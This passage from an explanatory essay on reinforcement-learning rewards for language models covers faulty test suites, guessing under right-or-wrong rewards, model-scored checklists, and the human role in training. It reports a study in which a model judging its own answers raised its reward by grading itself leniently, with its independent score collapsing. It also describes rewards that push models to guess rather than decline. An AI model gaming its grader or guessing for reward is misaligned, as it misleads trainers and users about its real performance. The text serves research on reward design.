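These audits covered tests used to evaluate finished models, so they don't show how many training tasks have the same faults. In training, such faults would do more harm than a misleading score. If 15 of 16 correct repairs failed because the tests required a particular class name, GRPO would discourage all 15 and strongly reinforce the one that happened to guess the name.

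A simple right-or-wrong reward also doesn't penalize guessing, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions. V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was modest. Other causes are possible, since some models trained only to imitate long reasoning also stopped declining to answer.

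### Checklists scored by a model

Many tasks have no reference answer and no complete set of tests. DeepSeek says it is hard to build a dependable reward for writing, for example. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version in *Soft-SVeRL*. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. During training, another model judges each item separately, and the reward is the share of items that the answer satisfies. If a prompt asks for a product description under 100 words that mentions the price and avoids the word "best", an answer that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 0.67.

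Partial credit separates answers that would all get 0 from a strict judge. Averaging several judgements also reduces noise. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K) for K items, which is 0.25 for a single verdict and 0.0625 for four items. The benefit shrinks if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every item. A drawback of partial credit is that an answer that fails the most important requirement can still earn most of the reward.

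The checklist rewards improved scores on instruction-following tests by up to 11.1 points. The researchers then tried *self-verification*, in which the model being trained also judges its own answers. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model can raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better answers. By update 400, its score on an independent test had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues stabilised training by continuing to train the model's judgement on labelled examples and penalising it for approving everything.

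They could detect the collapse because they had chosen instructions that an ordinary program could also check. For essays or advice, developers would have no such check and would need people to read samples. Even a separate model judge needs testing, because Tu and colleagues report that small changes, such as reordering the options, can shift a judge's scores by as much as the improvements researchers claim.

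### What people still decide

Even when a program scores every episode, people choose the tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On a test of competitive programming, coverage rose for one model and fell for the other. Good tasks can also take a lot of work to produce. Yan and colleagues note that about 1,000 people with graduate degrees wrote the 2,500 questions in a well-known test of expert knowledge.

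A few demonstrations can help when a model fails every attempt at a problem and so gets no signal from a verifiable reward. Yan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 46,000 problems, only 128 of which had worked solutions. Their method used the solutions mainly early in training and for problems the model couldn't solve. It did better than rival methods given the same 128 solutions, and matched some that used tens of thousands. The experiment covered one small model, but it suggests that developers might not need many demonstrations to get a model past the stage where every attempt fails.

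There is a strong case that people no longer need to guide training where programs can check the results. R1-Zero made its largest gains without people judging any of its answers, over far more updates than DeepSeek was willing to run with preference rewards. Asking people to score 5.3 million episodes would have been impractical, and demonstrations might have taught the model to reason less thoroughly.

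The counterargument is that people still guided the model, but earlier and in other ways. People wrote most of the text the base model learned from, as well as the problems, reference answers and tests. R1-Zero was also a poor assistant until DeepSeek added readable examples and preference rewards. Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer a program can check.

The original claim is now too strong if it means that people must judge a model's answers during training. It is much harder to dispute if it means that people must decide what counts as success, though they can get that wrong too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as human-validated but rates it as flawed. A mistake in a test affects every episode the test scores, whereas a labeller's mistake affects one comparison.
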